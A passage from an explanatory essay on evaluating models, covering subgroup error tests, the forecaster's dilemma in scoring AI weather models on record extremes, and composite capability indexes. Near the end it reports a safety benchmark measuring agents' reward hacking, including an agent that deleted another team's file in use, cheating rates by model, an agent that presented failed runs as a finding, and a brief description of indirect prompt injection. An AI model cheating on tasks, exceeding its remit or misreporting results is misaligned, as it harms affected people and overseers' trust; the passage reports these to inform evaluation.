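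The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 regions, each test then has a rate of 0.25 per cent, and the chance of any false alarm is just under 5 per cent. But the stricter test misses more real problems. In a region with 50 cases and an RMSE 25 per cent above normal, the chance of detecting the problem falls from about 74 per cent to 36 per cent.

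Slice Finder uses a less strict method called alpha-investing, partly because the number of groups it will test isn't known in advance. The search starts with an allowance for error. Each test uses some of it, and finding a weak group adds more. This limits the expected number of false discoveries to a set fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. Slice Finder tests the largest groups first and risks the whole allowance on each test, so it depends on finding real weaknesses early.

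Fresh data provide a simpler check. The modeller searches one set of test cases, writes down a rule defining each suspected region, and then measures the error in those regions on a second set. This also corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst result. If 20 equally good regions have 50 cases each, the one with the highest RMSE will appear about 19 per cent worse than average. On 50 new cases, its expected excess is zero. If the modeller tests only one suspected region on the new data, the true false-alarm rate is again 5 per cent.

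Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for both the search and the confirmation, and the shortage is worst in rare regions. Once the modeller has a rule for the suspected region, though, new cases can all come from that region. If the model is a surrogate, the modeller can generate them just by running the simulation again.

### Pooling across regions

When new cases are too expensive, a modeller can use the other regions to steady a noisy estimate. Let x be the logarithm of a region's RMSE, m the average of those logarithms over all regions and τ the standard deviation of the true values between regions. The pooled estimate is:

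m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + 1/(2n))

The term 1/(2n) is the sampling variance from the earlier formula. Suppose the typical RMSE is 1.0, regions usually differ by about 10 per cent (τ = 0.1), and one region has an RMSE of 1.5. The pooled estimate for that region is 1.07 if its RMSE comes from ten cases and 1.38 if it comes from 200.

Pooling hardly affects the four load levels because they differ so much. With τ estimated from the levels, the RMSE at level D falls from 6.0 to 5.8 °C. Pooling is more likely to mislead when most regions are alike and the model is truly bad in one small region. If the region with ten cases really has an RMSE of 1.5, the pooled estimate of 1.07 is far too low. A report that uses pooling should therefore give the unpooled RMSE and the number of cases beside each pooled estimate.

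## Can a score for extreme cases mislead too?

Grouping test cases by their inputs lets users look up how well a model performs under conditions they can recognize in advance. But many people most want to know how well it predicts certain outcomes, such as record heat. Calculating the error only on cases where the outcome was extreme can rank models in the wrong order, no matter how many cases there are, as a 2026 dispute over AI weather forecasts shows.

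### Record heat, cold and wind

Weather services traditionally forecast by solving the equations that govern the atmosphere. The leading model of this kind is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather and run much faster.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The AI models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. For each of 244,450 grid cells on land and each calendar month, Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017. They counted any value beyond these in 2020 as a record, so a mild day could be a heat record for January.

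There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce many heat records, because neighbouring cells and successive times count separately.

Over all cases, GraphCast and Fuxi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). Pangu-Weather did not, but all three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES for wind speed at nearly all lead times. On the heat, cold and wind records alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost all lead times. The results for 2018 were similar.

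The overall RMSE could not have revealed this. Counting two times a day, 2020 has about 179 million cases, and fewer than one in a thousand is a heat record. Given that share, the weighted sum allows the RMSE on heat records to be up to 33 times the overall RMSE.

The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. The bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but by much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data, while physical equations have no such limit.

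*Physics World* reported the study under a broad headline, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026). Whether the evidence supports the headline's claim depends on what an error on record-breaking cases measures.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose an outcome is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and nothing helps to predict which it will be. The mean is 1. The table compares three forecasts that never change:

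| Forecast | Squared error when the outcome is 10 | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean absolute error, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 0 | 90 | 9 |
| Always 1 (the mean) | 81 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Always 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Always forecasting 10 is perfect on the extreme cases, but its mean squared error over all cases is ten times that of forecasting the mean. A score restricted to the extreme cases leaves out the other 90 per cent of cases, where a forecast of 10 is a false alarm.

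A forecaster whom people judge only after disasters does best by always predicting disaster, even though such forecasts are useless. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and mentions the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after they failed to warn the public, and the supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

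The dilemma also affects forecasts that contain real information. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, one forecaster knows everything that is predictable about an outcome and forecasts its mean, while an "extremist" has the same knowledge but always adds 2.5 to that mean. The extremist's mean squared error is 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the first forecaster. On the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, however, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcome highly predictable, the first forecaster had the lower error on the extreme cases too.

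### Why training on squared error mutes extremes

HRES doesn't add a constant to its forecasts. But AI weather models have a reason to be less extreme than HRES, because their developers usually train them to minimize squared or absolute error. For any forecast x of an uncertain outcome Y:

Expected squared error = Var(Y) + (mean of Y − x)²

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best choice of x is the mean. In the example, the variance is 9, so the expected squared error is 9 + 0 = 9 for a forecast of 1 and 9 + 81 = 90 for a forecast of 10. For absolute error, the best forecast is the median, which is 0 here, so the forecaster would never predict a 10.

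In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulates a volatile asset price to show how much the choice of error measure matters. A statistician who knows the true mean each day has a lower mean squared error than a pessimist who always predicts 0.05 (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97).

Suppose tomorrow's temperature has an equal chance of being 30 °C or 40 °C, and the local record high is 38 °C. A model trained on squared error should forecast 35 °C, because that minimizes the expected squared error. This forecast is below the record, even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. A physics simulation follows one possible course of the weather, so it ends near 30 °C or near 40 °C.

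This difference can reproduce Zhang and colleagues' main pattern even when two forecasts contain the same information. Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from the average. A "bold" forecast varies as much as the real temperatures and has a correlation of 0.9 with them. A "muted" forecast is the bold one multiplied by 0.9, the factor that minimizes squared error:

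| | Bold | Muted |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all days | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| RMSE on days when the temperature is 3 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Average forecast on days when the temperature is 3 | 2.70 | 2.43 |
| Average temperature on days when the forecast is 3 | 2.70 | 3.00 |

The muted forecast is slightly better overall and much worse on the extreme days, although multiplication turns either forecast into the other. On average, the muted forecast falls short by 19 per cent of the temperature's distance from normal, so its bias grows in proportion to that distance even though the forecast has no cap. The growing bias that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence of a cap than it appears.

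Forecasting extremes more often isn't enough to score better on them, though. If HRES picked at random between the two temperatures above, its RMSE on the 40 °C days would be 7.1 °C, compared with 5 °C for always forecasting 35 °C. HRES's success on records suggests that its forecasts contained about as much information as the AI models', that they ran too warm on hot days, or both.

### Grouping by forecast instead

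The last row of the table groups days by the forecast, and there the muted forecast does better, unlike in the rows above. When the muted forecast is 3, the temperature averages 3, so a user can rely on the forecast without correcting it, but when the bold forecast is 3, the temperature averages only 2.7.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to explain the difference between grouping items by actual sales and grouping them by forecast. A forecast of average sales is always above zero, so it was too high for every item that sold nothing that day. Forecasts tend to be too low for items with very high sales, because picking out the best sellers partly means picking out lucky days. Both happen even if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that items with a forecast of 10 sell 10 on average. Tichy therefore recommends grouping items by forecast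 and checking the average sales in each group.

Zhang and colleagues discussed the forecaster's dilemma and ran a check of this kind. They compared HRES with a version of GraphCast that its developers had adapted to the European centre's data, using only the cases where both models forecast a record. HRES still had the lower error, though on a much smaller set of cases.

This result counts against the idea that GraphCast is merely a muted copy of HRES, because a muted copy would have won. But the check leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone. It can also favour bold forecasts, because an extreme outcome is more likely when two partly independent forecasts agree on it. Suppose two simulations each have a correlation of 0.9 with the temperature, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. If both show 3, the temperature will average 2.98, so a bold forecast of 3 is closer to that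 average than a muted forecast of 2.7.

Forecasters can also exploit a test that selects cases by forecast. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems, A and B, in hours when either forecasts at least 20 mm. B's forecasters see A's forecast before issuing their own. If A's forecast is below 20 mm and B's forecasters also expect less than 20, but think a forecast of 20 would beat A's, they can issue 20 and bring that hour into the comparison. If the agency instead uses only the hours when A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's forecasters can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9. Nobody suggests that the weather models' forecasts were manipulated this way, but the selected cases still depend on how often each model forecasts extremes.

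Zhang and colleagues' precision–recall curves are stronger evidence for HRES. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down to produce more or fewer predicted records, then compared precision at equal recall. This comparison counts false alarms and largely compensates for muting. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind. But in the main version, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the European centre's own analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the time, so the two sets of records differed slightly.

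### Scores that count false alarms

Two kinds of score emphasize extremes without discarding the other cases. Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error is for forecasts of a single number. Let t be the threshold, x the forecast and y the outcome:

- Hit (x and y both above t): (x − y)²
- Miss (only y above t): (y − t)²
- False alarm (only x above t): (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y)
- Neither above t: 0

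The score averages these over all cases. Forecasting the mean still minimizes the expected score, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. But the penalty for an error that crosses the threshold depends on its direction. If the threshold is a record of 38 °C, forecasting 37 when the temperature reaches 39 gets a penalty of 1, while forecasting 39 when it reaches only 37 gets a penalty of 3, although the ordinary squared error is 4 in both cases.

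In the example with equal chances of 30 and 40 °C, always forecasting 35 °C gets an average score of 2, and always forecasting 40 °C gets 18. The 35 °C forecast scores better even though it never warns of the record temperatures that occur half the time. This score is therefore a poor way to choose a model for anyone who would rather have a false alarm than a missed heatwave.

The alternative is to forecast probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If an event happens 10 per cent of the time and nothing helps to predict it, the honest forecast of 10 per cent gets:

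0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

Always forecasting 100 per cent gets a score of 0.90, and always forecasting 0 per cent gets 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the honest forecast does best. But if an evaluator counts only the cases where the event happened, the forecast of 100 per cent gets a perfect 0. Using probabilities therefore doesn't remove the dilemma when the evaluator selects cases by outcome.

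The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by adding it up over every possible threshold. A threshold-weighted version adds up only the levels above t:

∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, this score restores the correct ranking, with 0.018 for the honest forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. But a forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution gets 0.019, almost as good as the honest one. The ordinary CRPS separates these two more clearly, with 0.46 for the honest forecaster and 0.57 for the uninformed one. Concentrating on the extremes can make it harder to tell an informed forecast from an uninformed one.

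### Three scores, three rankings

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of score matters in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, published in October. They compared HRES with the AI models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, in versions adapted for everyday operation. All four models started from the European centre's analysis and were scored against the same kind of data. The tests covered 708 start times in 2022 and lead times from one to ten days, and used the same definition of a record as Zhang and colleagues.

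They applied three scores to the same forecasts of records:

- **Outcome-weighted squared error**, which counts only the cases where a record occurred. HRES generally did best, as in the earlier study.
- **Threshold-weighted squared error**, Taggart's score. HRES did much worse than all the AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best.
- **Threshold-weighted potential CRPS**, which converts each model's forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. No model won consistently. Aurora was best for heat ten days ahead, and Pangu-Weather was generally worst.

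The models' forecasts of heat records, combined over all lead times, show why the rankings differ:

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per 100 that occurred | Share of threshold-weighted error due to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 | 19% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 | 31% |

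For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 53 and raised about 99 false alarms, while Aurora caught 27 and raised about 11. The outcome-weighted score ignores the false alarms. The threshold-weighted score includes them, but Biegert and colleagues warn that it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record.

HRES forecast about as many cold and wind records as occurred, but often at the wrong place or time. The AI models forecast too few records of all three kinds.

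The potential CRPS avoids both problems by measuring how much information a forecast contains. For each model and place, it converts forecasts into probabilities based on what happened after similar forecasts, with the constraint that a higher forecast never implies lower temperatures. If a record of 39 °C often follows a model's forecast of 36 °C, the probabilities reflect that. The bold and muted forecasts would get identical scores if the threshold stayed the same.

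The conversion uses the test outcomes, so the score measures what a model could achieve after correction, not what users received. An earlier study of forecasts for 2020, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), tried a fairer version for HRES and Pangu-Weather, with the conversion based on 2018 and 2019. The ranking of the two models stayed largely the same for the hottest and coldest 1 per cent of temperatures and similar extremes. With the usual conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for temperature, wind, pressure and rain at every lead time. That is a clearer win for AI than in the October study, which used a different year, a finer grid and the European centre's analysis instead of ERA5.

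Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted error in the October study into parts. The models were about equally good at identifying which cases were more likely to break records, apart from Pangu-Weather, which was somewhat worse. Most of the difference in error came from miscalibration, meaning forecasts were systematically too high or too low. Correcting this could improve the forecasts without adding any information about the weather.

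### Comparing probabilities with probabilities

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object to comparing HRES with AI models that forecast the mean, because HRES follows one possible course of the weather while those models average over many. They instead compared systems that each produce many forecasts. The European centre's ensemble runs 50 slightly different physics simulations, and the share of runs that exceed a record gives the forecast probability of exceeding it. Two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, also produce dozens of possible outcomes.

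Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better. A standard statistical correction improved the ensemble's score by 14 per cent. Both AI models also outperformed the ensemble on threshold-weighted CRPS at every lead time.

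Depending on the lead time, between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than all 50 physics simulations, while between 9 and 17 per cent were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's forecasts. This measure includes only cases where a record occurred, so a model can score well by overstating the chance of records. The corrected physics ensemble scored about as well as WeatherNext 2, but its probabilities implied about 39 per cent more records than occurred. WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied only about 3 per cent too many, so its good score didn't come from overstating the chance of records.

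The choice of reference data greatly affected the results. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records by Wessel and colleagues' definition, and the European centre's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models had a clear advantage when scored against the analysis, which their developers had used to adapt them. The results were mixed when scored against ERA5, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records forecast three days ahead.

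Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 per cent better than the ensemble's at 72 hours and 19 per cent better at 84 hours. Station readings also feed into both ERA5 and the analysis, but neither AI model had trained on them directly, so they are the best evidence in the study that the AI models' advantage is real. At 72 hours, though, that advantage is smaller than when the forecasts are scored against the analysis.

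### What remains disputed

The probabilistic results weaken the broad claim that physics-based models are better for extreme weather. But they concern different AI models and a different physics-based forecast, so they don't show that Zhang and colleagues' results were only an artefact. HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of the physics ensemble in more than 80 per cent of record cases, so a model can beat the ensemble on record heat without beating HRES.

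Muting explains Zhang and colleagues' results least well at short lead times. In the example with the bold and muted forecasts, raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the muted forecast's extra RMSE on the extreme days from 31 per cent to 5 per cent. If muting were the whole explanation, HRES's advantage should be small a day ahead, when weather is most predictable, and grow with lead time. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, with the largest gap at short lead times. In the October study, HRES also did best at short lead times on the potential CRPS, which corrects for muting. HRES may really be better at short lead times, though part of its lead there could come from the reference data, which the European centre produces with a closely related system.

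It is also unclear how well AI models can predict weather beyond anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have the same difficulty as the others, since they learn from the same history. Wessel and colleagues don't rule this out, but in their test two probabilistic models beat the physics ensemble on record heat in 2022. A model may also have learned from similar weather in other regions. The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* attributes success on unprecedented events to this, and Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, in one year, so it is still unclear how well probabilistic models predict record cold, wind and rain.

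For forecasts of a single number, there isn't yet an agreed score for extremes. Biegert and colleagues leave open whether a suitable one exists.

### Should cases be grouped by input, forecast or outcome?

Each way of grouping cases answers a different question:

| Group cases by | Question it answers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input, such as place or season | How large are the errors in these conditions? | Nobody may have thought of the conditions where the model fails |
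| Forecast, such as every forecast of a record | What usually happens after such a forecast? | Misses drop out, and each model selects different cases |
| Outcome, such as every record that occurred | How well did the model predict these events? | False alarms drop out, so exaggeration can win |

Evaluators should rank models on all the cases, or on a group they can define before seeing either the forecasts or the outcomes. Grouping cases by forecast is the right way to check whether users can take a model's predictions at face value. Grouping them by outcome is still useful for counting the heatwaves a model missed, but evaluators should report that count with the number of false alarms.

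Evaluators can also focus on extremes without selecting cases by outcome. For instance, they could take all three-day forecasts that start when the temperature is within 2 °C of the local record for the month. Records would be much more common in this group than in the full test set, but they would not always occur, so false alarms would worsen the score of a model that always predicted a record.

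## Is one summary number ever enough?

Ranking weather models on all their forecasts still requires a single score. Temperature forecasts share a unit, but people also often rank general AI systems by a single number, even though writing software, answering legal questions and proving theorems have no common unit.

### The case for a single score

A list of scores rarely produces a ranking. If two models each have an even chance of winning on each of ten tasks, independently, the chance that one of them wins on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. In nearly every other case, choosing a model means deciding how much a win on one task counts against a loss on another. A single score fixes those weights once, for every model.

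Training also requires a single number. A training algorithm repeatedly changes a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its loss. If developers care about two kinds of loss, they have to combine them into one weighted loss, because a change that reduces one may increase the other.

A single score also uses all the data, so it is less noisy than scores for small regions. If a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions correctly, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points overall, but 5.7 points for each of 20 topics with 50 questions each.

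A score agreed in advance leaves less room to pick a flattering result. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival, and each has an even chance of leading on any of 20 benchmarks. The new model will lead on at least three 99.98 per cent of the time, so its developer can almost always advertise three wins. If the developer has to report the average over all 20, the new model has an even chance of coming second.

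A single composite score can also show trends that last longer than any one benchmark, by linking old benchmarks to new ones. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the leading models get nearly everything right and the benchmark can no longer separate them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The best-known composite of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. A plain average would not work, because few models have taken all of the benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. The index instead assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

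Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the known scores. Psychologists use a similar method, item response theory, to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test.

Here is how the formula works for two invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1:

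| Model's ECI | Easy benchmark (D = 110) | Hard benchmark (D = 170) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 2% | 45% |
| 150 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

Going from 150 to 170 adds less than 2 points on the easy benchmark but 38 on the hard one. If enough other models have results on both benchmarks, Epoch can estimate how much harder the hard one is. It can then compare a model that has results only on the easy benchmark with one that has results only on the hard one. In practice, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

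The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that a score means nothing except in comparison with other scores. It also lists several limitations:

- A highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.
- Developers can optimize a model for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate it. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, so the index may understate how far those models are behind.
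- Developers may publish only their best results. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.
- A model's score can shift slightly when Epoch adds data about other models, because it estimates everything together.

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals like this. The dispute affects claims about whether progress is speeding up, but not rankings, because stretching part of a scale leaves the order of the models unchanged. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. At that rate, three models with scores of 130, 140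 and 150 would show steady progress on the index, but if the first had a time horizon of one hour, the others would have horizons of about four and 16 hours.

### A tie at the top

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both, along with four other models, on tasks Epoch's staff do. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

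Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to human work. The previous versions of the two models had also tied on similar tasks in October. But some of the new models' failures were quite different. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

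An average of 65 per cent doesn't show how much of the work a model could take over. If every task met 65 per cent of its criteria, none would be acceptable. But if 65 per cent of tasks were perfect and the rest worthless, a company could hand over nearly two thirds of them, provided it knew which ones. Hong and colleagues report that the work on every task in their test would have been rejected or sent back for revision. They had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 can usually do it in one try. Including it as a sixth category with a score of 100 per cent would have raised Fable 5.1's average to 71 per cent.

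The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, also produces a single number, but one with a clear meaning. It avoids the first problem by counting only projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the test came out, and the later Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent.

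Epoch publishes separate index scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show differences that the general score hides. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these figures for the previous versions:

| | General score | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. A programmer who chose by the general score would have picked the model that scored lower in programming.

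GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have kept this weakness. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. Scores for single fields are less certain than the overall score because GDPx has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field. If each task were marked pass or fail, a score near 50 per cent in one field would have a standard error of more than 11 points.

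### How much does one factor explain?

A single score would lose little information if models that are good at one task were good at all of them, and there is evidence that this is largely true. David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) analysed two public leaderboards, with 1,232 and 88 models, and found that a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in performance. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), a study of 29 models and 27 tasks led by Ryan Burnell, found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the results better than one.

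These studies covered models that are now old, and the share that one factor explains depends heavily on which models are included. Suppose a model's result on each of ten benchmarks is the sum of its general ability and a part specific to that benchmark, and the specific parts are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then:

ρ = Var(general ability) / (Var(general ability) + 1)

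The largest share of the variance that a single factor can explain is (1 + 9ρ)/10:

| Models included | Standard deviation of general ability | ρ | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong | 3 | 0.9 | 91% |
| Only the leading ones | 0.5 | 0.2 | 28% |

The benchmarks and the specific skills are the same in both rows. As with R-squared, a wider spread of cases produces a higher share. A share of 85 per cent therefore supports using one number to separate weak models from strong ones, but it is little help in comparing two models at the top.

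Other work looks for what the general factor leaves out. A 2025 Epoch article, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, describes a second pattern named after Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to do better on agent tasks and worse on mathematics than their general capability would suggest. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. It also includes human results, which fit poorly on a single scale because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

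### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose two models get these scores out of 100:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 65 |
| Law | 60 | 70 |
| Translation | 65 | 75 |
| Average, equal weights | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| Average, half the weight on coding | 71.3 | 68.8 |

A leads B by 15 points on coding and trails by 10 on each of the other tasks. If coding has a weight of w, A's overall lead is 15w − 10(1 − w), or 25w − 10, so A wins when coding counts for more than 40 per cent. If A were at least as good as B on every task, no choice of weights could make B the winner.

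An evaluator can reverse the ranking without meaning to choose weights. If they added a second coding benchmark with the same results as the first, a plain average of the four benchmarks would give coding half the weight, and A would win. Leaving out a task gives it a weight of zero. GDPx leaves out government and real estate because Kan and colleagues want to measure the fields where the most advanced models will have the most impact. They criticize benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. Either way of choosing fields can be reasonable, but a property company would learn little from GDPx.

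The Epoch index takes its weights from a statistical fit, which gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most information about general capability. This prevents anyone from setting the weights to favour a particular model. But the result depends on which benchmarks are included, and the benchmarks that best measure general capability aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to a user.

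Revising an index can also change the result. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that product comparisons showed Fable 5.1 ahead by 66 to 61 on a leading independent index, but those figures came from an outdated version. Both models scored 53 on the current version.

### From one score to a table of results

One response to these problems is to publish many scores. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University released in 2022, tested 30 language models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarizing news. It used seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Not every metric makes sense for every scenario, but HELM covered 98 of the 112 combinations. Before HELM, models were hard to compare because the average model had results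 on only 18 per cent of the core scenarios.

HELM still needed a way to rank the models. It used the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios. This avoids adding up scores with different units, but the order of two models can depend on which others take part:

| | Model A | Model B | Models C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 81 | 80 | 60 |
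| Scenario 2 | 81 | 80 | 60 |
| Scenario 3 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Win rate, A and B only | 67% | 33% | |
| Win rate, all four models | 67% | 78% | |

Adding C and D puts B ahead, although A's and B's scores haven't changed. The win rate also ignores the size of each win, so when only A and B are compared, A's two one-point wins outweigh B's 40-point win. A later version of the leaderboard, HELM Capabilities (2025), ranks models by their average score instead.

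In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues went further, asking researchers to break results down by the features of the test cases that might affect performance, as *Gender Shades* did for faces, and to publish the result for every case. Readers can then form their own groups instead of being limited to those the researchers chose, apply their own weights, and check whether two models fail on the same cases. HELM had already released its models' inputs and outputs, and the study that found three factors drew on HELM's results.

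If evaluators publish every case, developers may train their models on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. Some evaluators therefore now keep their questions secret. They can still publish each case's category and result, which is enough for readers to calculate their own averages.

### Cheating rates over 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan faced the same choice with *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a safety test it published in December 2026. The test has 17 benchmarks, and its items are private. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. In one example, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using.

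The headline figure in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It is 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal describes the last figure as a share of scenarios, but a model that cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs in every scenario would get the same score.

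Each scenario counts for a twenty-fifth of the average, so the average limits what could have happened in any one of them:

- GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in at most about 20 per cent of runs in any scenario, because 25 × 0.8 = 20.
- Claude Fable 5.2 could have cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, or about 4 per cent of the time in all of them.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, because cheating every time in 15 would give an average of only 60 per cent.

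The average is enough to show that Gemini 3.8 Flash has a widespread problem, but for Fable 5.2, a company would need to know where the cheating happened. Gray Swan publishes data for each of the scenarios' 11 simulated environments, so the company can look up the one most like its own work.

However, the environment results will be noisy. Even the average is uncertain, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent. Gray Swan repeats each version of a scenario only five times, and five runs without a failure, like five passed scenarios, can't rule out a failure rate of 45 per cent.

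The tracker doesn't combine its 17 benchmarks into one safety score, and its results show how such a score could mislead. Google's newest Gemini models did worse than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on cheating but were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. A company whose agents read emails from strangers might care more about the second result.

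### Which questions can one number answer?

One number is enough when the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual errors. Suppose a shop loses £2 for every item it orders too many or too few, whatever the product. Its total loss is £2 times the number of forecasts times the MAE, so it loses the least money with the model that has the lowest MAE on its usual mix of products. A breakdown by product would help only if the shop could use different models for different products.

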